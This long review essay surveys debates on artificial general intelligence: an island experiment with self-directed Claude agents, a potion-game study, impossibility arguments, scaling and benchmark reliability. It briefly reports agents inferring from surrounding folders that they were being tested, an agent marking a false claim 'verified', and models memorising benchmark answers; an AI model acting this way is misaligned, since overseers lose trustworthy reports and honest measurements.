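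Some of the notes did harm. The seventh agent had written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and the agent built taller towers after Cloos and colleagues deleted the note. The twelfth agent had written that jumping was useless for climbing, marked the claim as "verified", and advised its future self not to waste time trying. It followed this advice and stayed on the ground during both the tests and its free time.

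The designers also learned a trick from the agents. A cube thrown straight up from the ground at full speed falls short of the top of the Spire. Six agents discovered that if they threw it in the middle of a jump, the cube kept the speed of the jump and went much higher. One of them then tested this by throwing a cube on the way down, and as expected, it didn't go as high as one thrown from the ground. The first agent took 19 minutes to land a cube on the Spire without notes about this trick, and one minute with them.

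Cloos and colleagues had not known that their island allowed this. GPT-5.5 had written the island's program from their description and added a rule they hadn't mentioned, that thrown objects keep part of the thrower's speed. The agents had no access to the code, so they had to find the rule by throwing things and watching where they went, as people did with the laws of motion. Roli and colleagues could say that the trick was implicit in a program all along, but that program defined the agents' surroundings, not the agents themselves.

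The agents weren't always this careful about physics. One concluded that the ring flew further than a cube because its shape was more aerodynamic, even though the island had no air.

These tests show that the agents learned something useful from activities they had picked themselves, but not that picking the activities helped. Testing that would require another group to spend 30 hours on the same island doing assigned tasks, such as building a tower in the first hour and bowling in the second. If that group did as well in the tests, the benefit would come from spending time there and taking notes.

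### Six potions

The island experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have done more with their time. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a much simpler setting, an alchemy game.

The player can brew six potions. Each has a secret recipe of two or four ingredients, which the player must add in the right order. In every round the player picks a potion to aim for, then picks ingredients, and gets either the potion or an empty flask. Some recipes build on others, so solving an easy potion can help with a hard one, but the player isn't told which. After some practice rounds with assigned potions, the player chooses freely for 144 rounds. A surprise test then covers all six recipes and two new potions whose recipes the player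 could work out from the others.

Nobody paid the people extra for learning recipes or warned them about the test. Someone who solved one easy potion and brewed it 144 times would have a perfect record until the test, and would then fail most of it. One of the measures that Molinaro and colleagues used for how widely a player spreads her choices is their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of rounds in which she aims for potion i. A player who only ever brews one potion has H = 0. If she brews one potion in 90% of the rounds and another in 10%, H is about 0.33, and if she aims for all six equally often, it reaches its maximum of about 1.79.

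People tended to explore gradually, learned to make more of the potions, and differed a good deal. Most of the models either found one recipe and stuck with it or did surprisingly badly. Each model behaved in its own way, and 50 runs of the same model were much more alike than 50 people were. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as the students in the original experiment would, helped only a little. The results held when Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words.

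The five models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments. All of them were old by the end of 2026, and GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum in the main experiment. Molinaro and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, which operated a computer to play the same version of the game as the human participants, and the results didn't change their conclusions. They didn't test Claude Opus 4.7, the model on the island, or anything as recent as GPT-6.

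A model that brews the same potion a hundred times may lack curiosity, or it may have inferred that the goal is to fill the flask, because every round ends with a full flask or an empty one. That inference would be natural for a model trained to succeed at tasks. A person who makes the same inference soon gets bored with full flasks and perhaps wonders what the other potions are for. Molinaro and colleagues conclude that these models wouldn't be good stand-ins for people in choosing which goals to pursue, and that conclusion holds under either explanation.

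The two studies are harder to reconcile on how much runs of the same model vary. The thirteen islanders behaved very differently from one another, while runs of the same model in the potion game were nearly interchangeable. One possible explanation is that the islanders had far more than the potion game's six options and kept notes for 30 hours, so a small early accident could have large effects later, as with the twelfth agent's mistaken note about jumping. Claude Opus 4.7 may also be more adventurous than the older models. Testing Claude Opus 4.7 in the potion game and the older models on the island would help separate these explanations.

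Cloos and colleagues did part of this. They put Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models from the potion game, on the island for ten hours, along with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Another model compared their play with the first ten hours of the Claude Opus 4.7 runs. It rated Opus highest and Haiku lowest, with Opus scoring about five times as high as Haiku.

### Where the goals came from

Stefan Szeider's *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which six models ran for a while with a memory and no task. Some started projects, some studied their own reasoning, and others speculated about their own nature. Several kinds of model did the same sort of thing every time. Training evidently gives a model strong tendencies that appear when nobody directs it.

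The most obvious outside influence on the island was the file that described the agents as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without it, and cut their own additions to the instructions to little more than where the files were and how to reach the world. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The agents don't seem to have needed anyone to tell them to be curious. However, five runs are few, and a fixed list of activities would not reveal subtler changes.

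Two other influences remained in those runs. One was the memory files, which were empty except for headings and advice to write down techniques, separate what the agent had verified from what it only suspected, and note what would confirm or refute a suspicion. The agent read this every hour, so it was nudged toward experiments before it had picked up any cubes.

The model often ended its turn, and would have done nothing more if the harness hadn't automatically replied asking it to continue. In early trials without hourly restarts, the agents became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in loops of idling. During the 30 hours on the island, they started fresh every hour. The automatic reply may well explain why the agents did anything at all, but it can't explain what they chose to do, because it contained nothing about sundials or bowling.

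It also told them that somebody wanted them to keep going. In early runs, before Cloos and colleagues sealed off the island, some agents worked out from the surrounding folders that they were part of an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. An agent that suspects this could easily infer that the researchers hope to see something interesting. Its general aim would then be an inferred goal, and the sundial would be only a subgoal. If nobody had any such hope, or the agent didn't care about it, the sundial would be much closer to a goal the agent chose for itself, since no fact could make it the wrong thing to build.

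Much of the content clearly comes from human writing. Nobody can see Orion from the island, and an agent that had never read about basketball would not look at a ring and think of a hoop. But borrowing ideas doesn't distinguish the agents from us. Children learn basketball from other people, and we still say that a girl who goes out to shoot hoops on a free afternoon has chosen to.

The choice of model mattered more than the file about curiosity. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 got the full instructions, including that file, but did much less than the Claude agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and as a group they spent more of their time resting or tidying their files than the Claude agents did. These agents also ran in different harnesses, so the difference isn't purely between models.

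A better experiment would vary three possible sources separately, in all eight combinations. Some agents would get the curious character, and others a contented one that likes peace and quiet. Some would get the reply that asks them to continue, while others could choose to sleep until the next hour without penalty. Some would have the detailed memory files, and others blank ones. If contented agents with blank files and permission to sleep still built sundials, the instructions could hardly be the source. Cloos and colleagues spent about $8,000 on model use for their whole study, so an experiment of this size is affordable.

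To test whether the agents are trying to please an audience, researchers could tell one group that they will study its records closely, and tell another group, truthfully, that they will delete its diaries unread and only count the cubes. The influence of human training data is harder to control for. Researchers would have to train a model on text that never mentions games, sports or ornaments, or build a world so strange that no human pastime fits it.

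Cloos and colleagues deleted notes from the files to see which skills would disappear, and they could also test individual goals this way. The twelfth agent drew figures and believed that it couldn't climb. If they deleted only its false note about jumping and gave it another 30 hours, it might climb the hills and stop drawing, which would suggest that it had drawn because it had nothing else to do. If it learned to climb but still came back down each hour to draw another figure, that would be better evidence that it preferred to draw.

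## Is there a separate proof that computers cannot match human intelligence?

A mathematical proof that computers cannot match human intelligence would settle the dispute, however well AI systems played new games. Researchers have offered several arguments of this kind that don't depend on whether anyone can list the uses of a screwdriver. Some hold that the mind does something no computer can compute. Others think the mind is too complex to model well enough to copy. Still others argue that finding a program that behaves like a person would take far too much computing, even with perfect data. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

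### Does the mind do something uncomputable?

Some tasks are impossible for any computer. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. But this limit would show a gap between computers and people only if people could always make the prediction, and nobody has shown that they can.

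The physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians do have such an ability. He held that for any consistent program, meaning one that never contradicts itself, a mathematician can see the truth of a statement about whole numbers that Gödel showed the program cannot prove. But she can be sure the statement is true only if she knows the program is consistent, and she may have no way of knowing that about a program as complicated as her own mind.

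The biologist Robert Rosen made a similar claim about living things. A cell's enzymes turn food into the parts the cell needs, but the enzymes wear out, so something has to replace them, and whatever does that needs replacing too. Rosen described an organism that makes all of these parts itself, so that the chain of dependence closes into a loop. He argued that no Turing machine can simulate this loop. If f stands for the metabolism, f depends on things that f itself helps to make, so any definition of it has the circular form

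f = G(f)

Computers can handle circular definitions, though. Programmers often define factorials by n! = n × (n − 1)!, with 0! = 1, and a computer can use this to work out that 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The lambda calculus, the formal language that Mossio and colleagues used for their model of self-production, has a general recipe for producing a suitable f for any G. Their model rebuts the claim that nobody can compute a circular organisation, but it does not rule out that real cells also do something else that is uncomputable.

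That question concerns the physical Church–Turing thesis. The ordinary Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can work out anything a person could work out by following fixed rules with pen and paper. Nobody can prove it, because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea, but every general model of computation so far has turned out to have the same power. The physical thesis is the stronger claim that a Turing machine could compute the behaviour of any physical system, including the brain.

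Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, argue that cognitive scientists have often treated the ordinary thesis as a limit on minds too. They think neither side can prove its case by mathematics alone. Mathematicians have proved that some questions about idealised physical systems have no computable answer. But these proofs all rely on some kind of infinity, such as unlimited precision, and nobody knows whether any such infinity exists in nature. Equally, a computer model that reproduces what an organism does may still leave out something about the organism.

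Radioactive decay is one candidate for an uncomputable process, because its timing appears to be truly random and no program could print the results in advance. But if brains need such random events, an engineer can supply them to a computer by attaching a Geiger counter.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands also describe an experiment in which a search program designed circuits to steer a robot by sight, testing each one on a real chip. The best circuits relied on physical quirks of that chip, and did worse when the researchers moved them to another part of it. Models based on a detailed analysis of the circuits failed to reproduce their behaviour. The experiment shows that a device can work well even though nobody can model it accurately, but not that its physics is uncomputable.

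They suspect that uncomputable processes may matter most for agency. They see no point at which a mind could really decide anything if each of its states follows from the previous one by a rule. They conjecture that living things may use a small uncomputable disturbance, since a large one would disrupt the regular processes that keep them alive. But a random event in the brain is no more a decision than an event that follows a rule, so they would still have to explain how the disturbance helps anyone choose.

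### A losing bet with a winning average

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument of their 2022 book that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that nobody can ever obtain the equations a computer would need to calculate what the brain does. The brain constantly changes, exchanges energy with its surroundings and responds differently in different contexts, and in their view mathematics can model such systems only partially. They are materialists and don't claim that the brain does anything a computer couldn't calculate if somebody supplied the right equations.

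The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. Rolling one die a thousand times gives an average of about 3.5, and so does rolling a thousand dice once. For a quantity X(t) that varies over time, the condition is

lim (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X] as T → ∞

where the left side is the average over one run and E[X] is the average over all possible runs.

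Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process that fails this condition from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chance. The average factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the bet seems to pay 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next goes from $100 to $150 to $90. Her money has shrunk by a factor of 0.9 over two rounds, which is √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible players is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

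Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning through the way engineers measure error. Suppose a program f predicts house prices. Its average error on n past sales is

R = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ describes a house, yᵢ is its actual price and ℓ measures how far off the prediction was. A small R is a good guide to future errors if the new houses come from the same distribution as the old ones. If a new tax changes what people will pay, a small R guarantees nothing. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future never comes from the same distribution as the training data.

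But a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn. Suppose a bag contains one coin that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time. You draw one at random and keep tossing it. The average over everyone who might draw a coin is 50% heads, while your own long-run average will be 90% or 10%, so the process isn't ergodic. Yet a program could work out which coin you had after a dozen tosses. A program could also learn the two factors in the gamble from past rounds and advise you not to play. Landgrebe and Smith rightly say that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems, but that means their conclusion has to rest on something other than non-ergodicity.

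Their stronger point is that learning from the past isn't guaranteed to work when the world changes, though it still can. The house-price program can detect that its errors are growing and give more weight to recent sales. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines won't be able to cope with text sequences that were not in their training material. By the time they wrote this in October 2026, Claude Fable 5 had already produced formulas nobody had written down before, for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

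### Two replies about what computers can represent

Landgrebe and Smith answer two objections from people who think AGI is possible. One relies on the 1989 universal approximation theorem, under which a neural network with a single hidden layer and enough units can match any continuous function as closely as you like over a bounded region of inputs. The objection is that if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to actions, some network can approximate it.

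They reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will ever find that network. They add that it applies to a fixed function with a fixed range of inputs, while people live in a changing world. These are good replies to anyone who offers the theorem as proof that AGI will happen, but they don't show that training will fail. A changing world doesn't rule out a fixed function either, because a function whose input includes everything a system has seen so far can respond differently as the evidence changes.

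The other objection is that computers can simulate physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer, which would have to be a quantum computer, could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is a physical system, so such a computer could simulate one.

Landgrebe and Smith point out that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that nobody can measure what a simulation would need: the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, along with everything around the brain that affects it. They are surely right that engineers won't build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle. They argue less convincingly that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and couldn't forecast an open world. Both limits also apply to a living person's brain, and we still call the person intelligent.

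### Do engineers need a model of the brain?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that because nobody can model the brain, nobody can build a machine as intelligent as a person. But evolution produced human brains without having a model. Engineers also train neural networks without first modelling the brain, and they often can't explain how the finished network solves a problem. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the network is itself a mathematical model, and that no such model captures a whole complex system. However, matching a person's ability doesn't require reproducing her behaviour. A chess program can beat a grandmaster even though nobody can predict every move she will make.

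People also have to live in a changing world, where experience can mislead them. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence, but people in fact prepare for years. In the spring of 2020, a restaurant owner with twenty years of sales records had little idea how many meals she would sell the next month. If she coped, she did so by noticing that the old pattern had ended, trying takeaway meals and seeing who bought them, with no guarantee from past experience that this would work.

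If a lack of guarantees made learning impossible, it would be impossible for her too. Landgrebe and Smith need to identify something her brain does that a machine can't. Since they believe the brain is entirely physical, this must be a physical process. Even if that process is hard to model, it doesn't follow that only brains can have the ability it produces.

They also argue that no training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, the skill people use unconsciously when they keep their balance on a bus, for example. People can't write such skills down, but a robot can produce its own data by moving and sensing what happens, like the four-legged robot that learns its gait from the forces in its legs.

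### Would finding the program take too long?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that cognition is a form of computation, which Rosen denied. On that assumption, a program that behaves like a person exists, but they claim to prove that nobody can find it in a reasonable time by learning from examples.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, n. When n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

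Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, without errors, and use any learning method that exists or ever will. Her computer has room for a program of size K. The program A that she produces has to meet this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice will be right 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program must do better than that by a small margin ε(n). She doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

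The proof connects her task to a puzzle. A source produces strings of bits and labels each string 0 or 1. You know that either a short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to say which. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this puzzle is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes.

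Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it several times on data from the puzzle and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If one of them beat chance, a perfect program would exist, and if none did, she could conclude that no perfect program existed. She would then have a fast method for every problem in NP.

The theorem therefore assumes that no fast method, even one that makes random choices, can solve every problem in NP. This is slightly stronger than the assumption that P and NP are different, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. The proof doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation of that hypothesis in October 2026 didn't affect it.

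The refutation does make it less clear how much computing an "intractable" problem would need. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to human-level situations would take an "astronomical" amount of resources. But an NP-hard problem might need 2 to the power √n steps, which is about 10³⁰ for n = 10,000 but only 1,024 for n = 100, so the amount of computing would depend heavily on the size of the situations.

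A problem can also be intractable in general while many useful cases of it are easy. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, remarks that AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people expected if P and NP were the same, although the mathematical question is still open.

### Human behaviour is not arbitrary data

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia wants to learn human behaviour, but the proof assumes that her method also works on data from any source that a computer can sample quickly. The proof shows that no fast method can learn all such sources, but human behaviour is only one of them, and it is highly structured. For instance, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves.

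Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying van Rooij and colleagues' reasoning to tasks simpler than human behaviour. The same reasoning would imply that no program can feasibly learn to label the photographs in the ImageNet collection, but neural networks learned to do this in 2012. It would even imply that no program can feasibly learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Networks succeeded on ImageNet partly because their design suited natural images. An engineer may likewise find a design that suits human behaviour, even if it would be useless on arbitrary data.

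A defender could reply that human behaviour includes some of the hard cases, since people can carry out complicated algorithms, such as encrypting a message. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that the learning problem might be much easier if the data included their notes. If the data left out a secret key, neither the program nor a human colleague could predict the encrypted message.

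The proof also depends on the limit on the program's size. Hirahara points out that in his hard cases, a standard algebraic method easily finds a rule that fits the data, and the difficulty is deciding whether a much shorter program would also work. The rule takes only about as many bits to write out as a single situation takes to describe, so anyone with room for a program of that length could use it. Language models take far more bits to store than most of the situations they deal with. Removing the limit would make these cases easy, but it wouldn't make everything learnable, because secure codes would still produce data that no fast method could predict.

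Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate the objection that existing AI already seems human-like. They reply that this impression comes from undemanding tests, and that stricter ones show large differences from people. Such differences exist, as when models answer vague requests without asking for clarification. But Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than chance, and language models predict what people write next far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that this success won't extend to longer and more complex situations. However, their theorem doesn't show this for human behaviour, and the situations people handle are limited in size.

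Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that a machine can learn to behave like a person. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. Anyone repairing their proof would have to define human-like behaviour with mathematical precision, then show that learning it is hard even for a method designed to learn it.

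## Will scaling current methods be enough?

Even if no theorem rules out AGI, engineers still need a way to build it. The leading AI companies have relied heavily on scaling, which means keeping broadly the same methods but using more computing power, data and training. Some of their leaders expect scaling to produce AGI within a few years. Many researchers think AGI is possible but will require new methods.

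### What scaling is supposed to do

Developers can scale current methods by giving a network more adjustable numbers, training it on more text, giving it more practice through reinforcement learning, or letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, for example by having it write out its reasoning before it answers.

When a network trains on text, its loss measures how badly it predicts what comes next. If it gave a probability p to the piece of text that actually came next, its loss on that piece is −ln p. A model that gave the right piece 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 90% has a loss of 0.11. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that the average loss falls in a regular way as developers add computing power, data and adjustable numbers. A simple version of such a scaling law is

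L(C) = E + A / C^α

where C is the computing used in training and E is the loss that remains however much anybody spends, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit A and α to past training runs. If α were 0.1, using ten times as much computing would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, and removing half of it would take about a thousand times as much.

Better prediction might bring better reasoning about situations, because much of what people write depends on the situation they are in. Suppose a model has to continue a plumber's report that reads "The ceiling drips only when the upstairs neighbours shower, so I opened up the..." A model that relies only on which words often go together might predict "roof". To give "bathroom floor" a high probability, it needs to represent something about where the water is coming from. Training on billions of such passages reinforces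 whatever helps the model predict them correctly.

But the formula predicts only the average loss, which could fall just because the model got better at spelling surnames. It doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when, so people who expect scaling to produce AGI need other evidence.

### The strong version

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a strong version of the scaling claim. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still believes a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017. He thinks clever new techniques matter little compared with seven things: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that stays useful at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable.

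Amodei's evidence includes the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of writing, mostly fiction, and getting better at that did not help much with other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. Amodei recalls seeing a model continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, in effect a rough statistical regression that nobody had trained it to do. He says reinforcement learning is now going the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then many other tasks. Scores rise by about the same amount each time developers multiply the length of training by the same factor. If ten times as much training raises a score from 40% to 50%, reaching 60% will take another tenfold increase.

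Amodei thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and his hunch is that it will take one to three. As Fortune (2025) points out, such predictions help justify the enormous sums companies are spending on hardware and energy.

Amodei is least sure about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Most ill-defined problems are like this. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and a request for "a better shop" doesn't come with one. Amodei argues that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over to others. Some do. For example, a model that practised asking questions about databases also asked better ones about software. But both of those tasks had answer keys, so they don't show how well a model would do without one.

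*Position* (2026) argues for building AGI from systems of agents instead of one ever-larger model. It accepts that scaling works but says diminishing returns make it a bottleneck. The scaling-law formula does imply diminishing returns, but they don't show where progress will stop, because a small fall in loss could still bring a valuable ability.

Electricity supply is a more definite limit. Amodei estimates that the industry is building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this figure triples every year. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in a little over six years, to three or four times the world's current average electricity use. Developers will therefore need more efficient chips and training methods as well as more data centres.

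### Critics who want a different algorithm

Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Amodei says his own hypothesis is basically the same. Yet Sutton thinks language models are the wrong thing to scale. In Patel's summary of Sutton's position, they can't learn on the job, and no amount of scaling will change that.

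Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. They also hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. Sutton concludes that engineers should build machines that never stop learning, while Landgrebe and Smith start from a similar premise about a complex, changing world and conclude that machines can never cope with it.

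Patel has tried using language models to pick the best clips from his interviews, and rates their work at about seven out of ten. A human editor would improve over six months of feedback, but Patel has found no comparable way to help the models improve. Amodei replied that a model can already take in a million pieces of text at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and learn from them while it works. Coding agents, he added, learn what they need by reading a company's existing code. Patel objected that few jobs have such a complete written record. That seems right, since much of what an editor learns about an interviewer's taste is never written down. Amodei thinks researchers have a good chance of solving learning on the job within a year or two, but that AI could transform the economy even if they don't.

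He also concedes that models learn from trillions of words, far more than any person ever sees. He suggests that training does part of what evolution did for us, because a network starts from random numbers and a baby's brain doesn't. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account what a system knew at the start. He can therefore accept that evolution gives people a lot of help and still object that adding data improves a system's skills without making it better at learning new ones. He favours combining neural networks with a search for short programs that explain a few examples.

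Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in February 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), Fortune reported. He wants systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data and predict events in outline. If somebody pushes a cup off a table, such a system should predict that it will fall and probably break, without predicting the path of every shard. The system would then plan by predicting the results of its possible actions.

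The systems that Sutton, LeCun and Chollet propose would all run on ordinary computers, so the argument made by Roli and colleagues would rule them out along with Amodei's. If scaling stalled, that would favour the research programmes of Sutton, LeCun and Chollet but would be little evidence for Roli and colleagues. Even if language models can't reach general intelligence, it doesn't follow that no machine can, because other algorithms might.

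### What experts expect

The best-known survey on scaling comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. For a report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, about 67% of them mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. In the survey, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

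TechSpot presented this as the opinion of all 475 respondents, but they chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may describe a much smaller group. The question was also about current approaches, so someone could doubt that those approaches would succeed and still expect AGI in ten years. Some respondents may have thought that current approaches lacked symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

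Later surveys asked about dates and achievements instead of scaling. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them at about 81% and another quarter at 30%. OpenAI's agents resolved one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, ten months after the forecasts.

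The same panel answered new questions in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert gave a 50% chance of its happening by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Combining these medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039, far below Amodei's 90% within ten years.

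The panel also forecast the longest software tasks AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Both forecasts concerned tasks with checkable answers, so they don't show that the experts are too cautious about everything else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, and that the wording of a question changes the answers substantially. The answers also depend on who is asked. In a forecasting exercise described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the volunteers were about right on benchmark scores for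 2025, and their median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030.

### Can test scores be trusted?

Much of the evidence that scaling has produced general ability consists of benchmark scores, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that many of these scores are unreliable. Companies train models on web pages that may include a published test's questions and answers. They also have strong reasons to tune their models to the tests that customers look at. Landgrebe and Smith cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people treat it as a target.

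Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software bugs. A model has to write a fix, and the project's own tests determine whether it works. Leading models reached about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on this subset. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct fixes. They also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official answers from memory.

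These two faults push the score in opposite directions, since remembered answers raise it and bad tests lower it by rejecting correct repairs. The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model had trouble with, where we would expect to find most of the bad tests. The audit shows that the score is a poor measure of skill, but not that the true level of skill is far lower.

Landgrebe and Smith also point to SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. When it came out, leading models scored about 23%, compared with over 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. The new tasks are deliberately longer and harder, so memorization doesn't explain the whole gap, as they acknowledge.

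Other kinds of tests also have problems. When researchers hid a wrong option from multiple-choice questions, some models could still guess it, which suggests they had seen the questions before. In rankings based on people's votes between two anonymous answers, a company can enter many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Models used to grade other models' answers tend to prefer longer ones.

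The objection therefore makes scores on public tests with published answers weaker evidence, including scores on the Sally and Anne stories. Some experiments may also understate the trouble models have with ambiguity, because a model that remembers a published task might fill in an instruction that researchers removed instead of noticing that it is missing.

Contamination can't explain the new mathematical results of 2026, because nobody had written the answers down. But companies announce their successes more readily than their failures, so we can't infer from these results how often a model succeeds. Hidden tests, such as the private games that ARC Prize uses for its official scores, also protect against memorised answers, but they protect less well against practice, because a company can train a model on thousands of similar games. A high score would then show that the model can learn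 new games of a familiar type, which is still more than remembering old ones.

Measuring AI's effect on real work avoids the problem of leaked answers, but the results are harder to interpret. Patel mentions a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. In February 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models gave an overall speed-up of 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. His figure is a rough personal impression, and such impressions can be far off, as they were for the programmers in the study.

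Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible. They also concede that models are still improving on tests designed to resist contamination, though more modestly.

### What counts as a current method?

Even when a gain in ability is real, it may not come from scale. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, released in 2025, 30 points higher out of 100 than GPT-4, released in 2023. Reasoning on new problems rose from 0 to 7 out of 10, mathematics from 4 to 10 and hearing from 0 to 6. Long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, stayed at 0. This pattern fits Sutton's complaint well. The scores don't show how much of the improvement in other areas came from scale, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to reason at length before answering.

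Since then, developers have given models better ways to keep notes, run programs and condense long records. On the ARC Prize games, scores rose both when GPT-6 Astra got a better harness and when newer models replaced older ones in the same harness. Companies usually change a model's size, data, training and harness together, and outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

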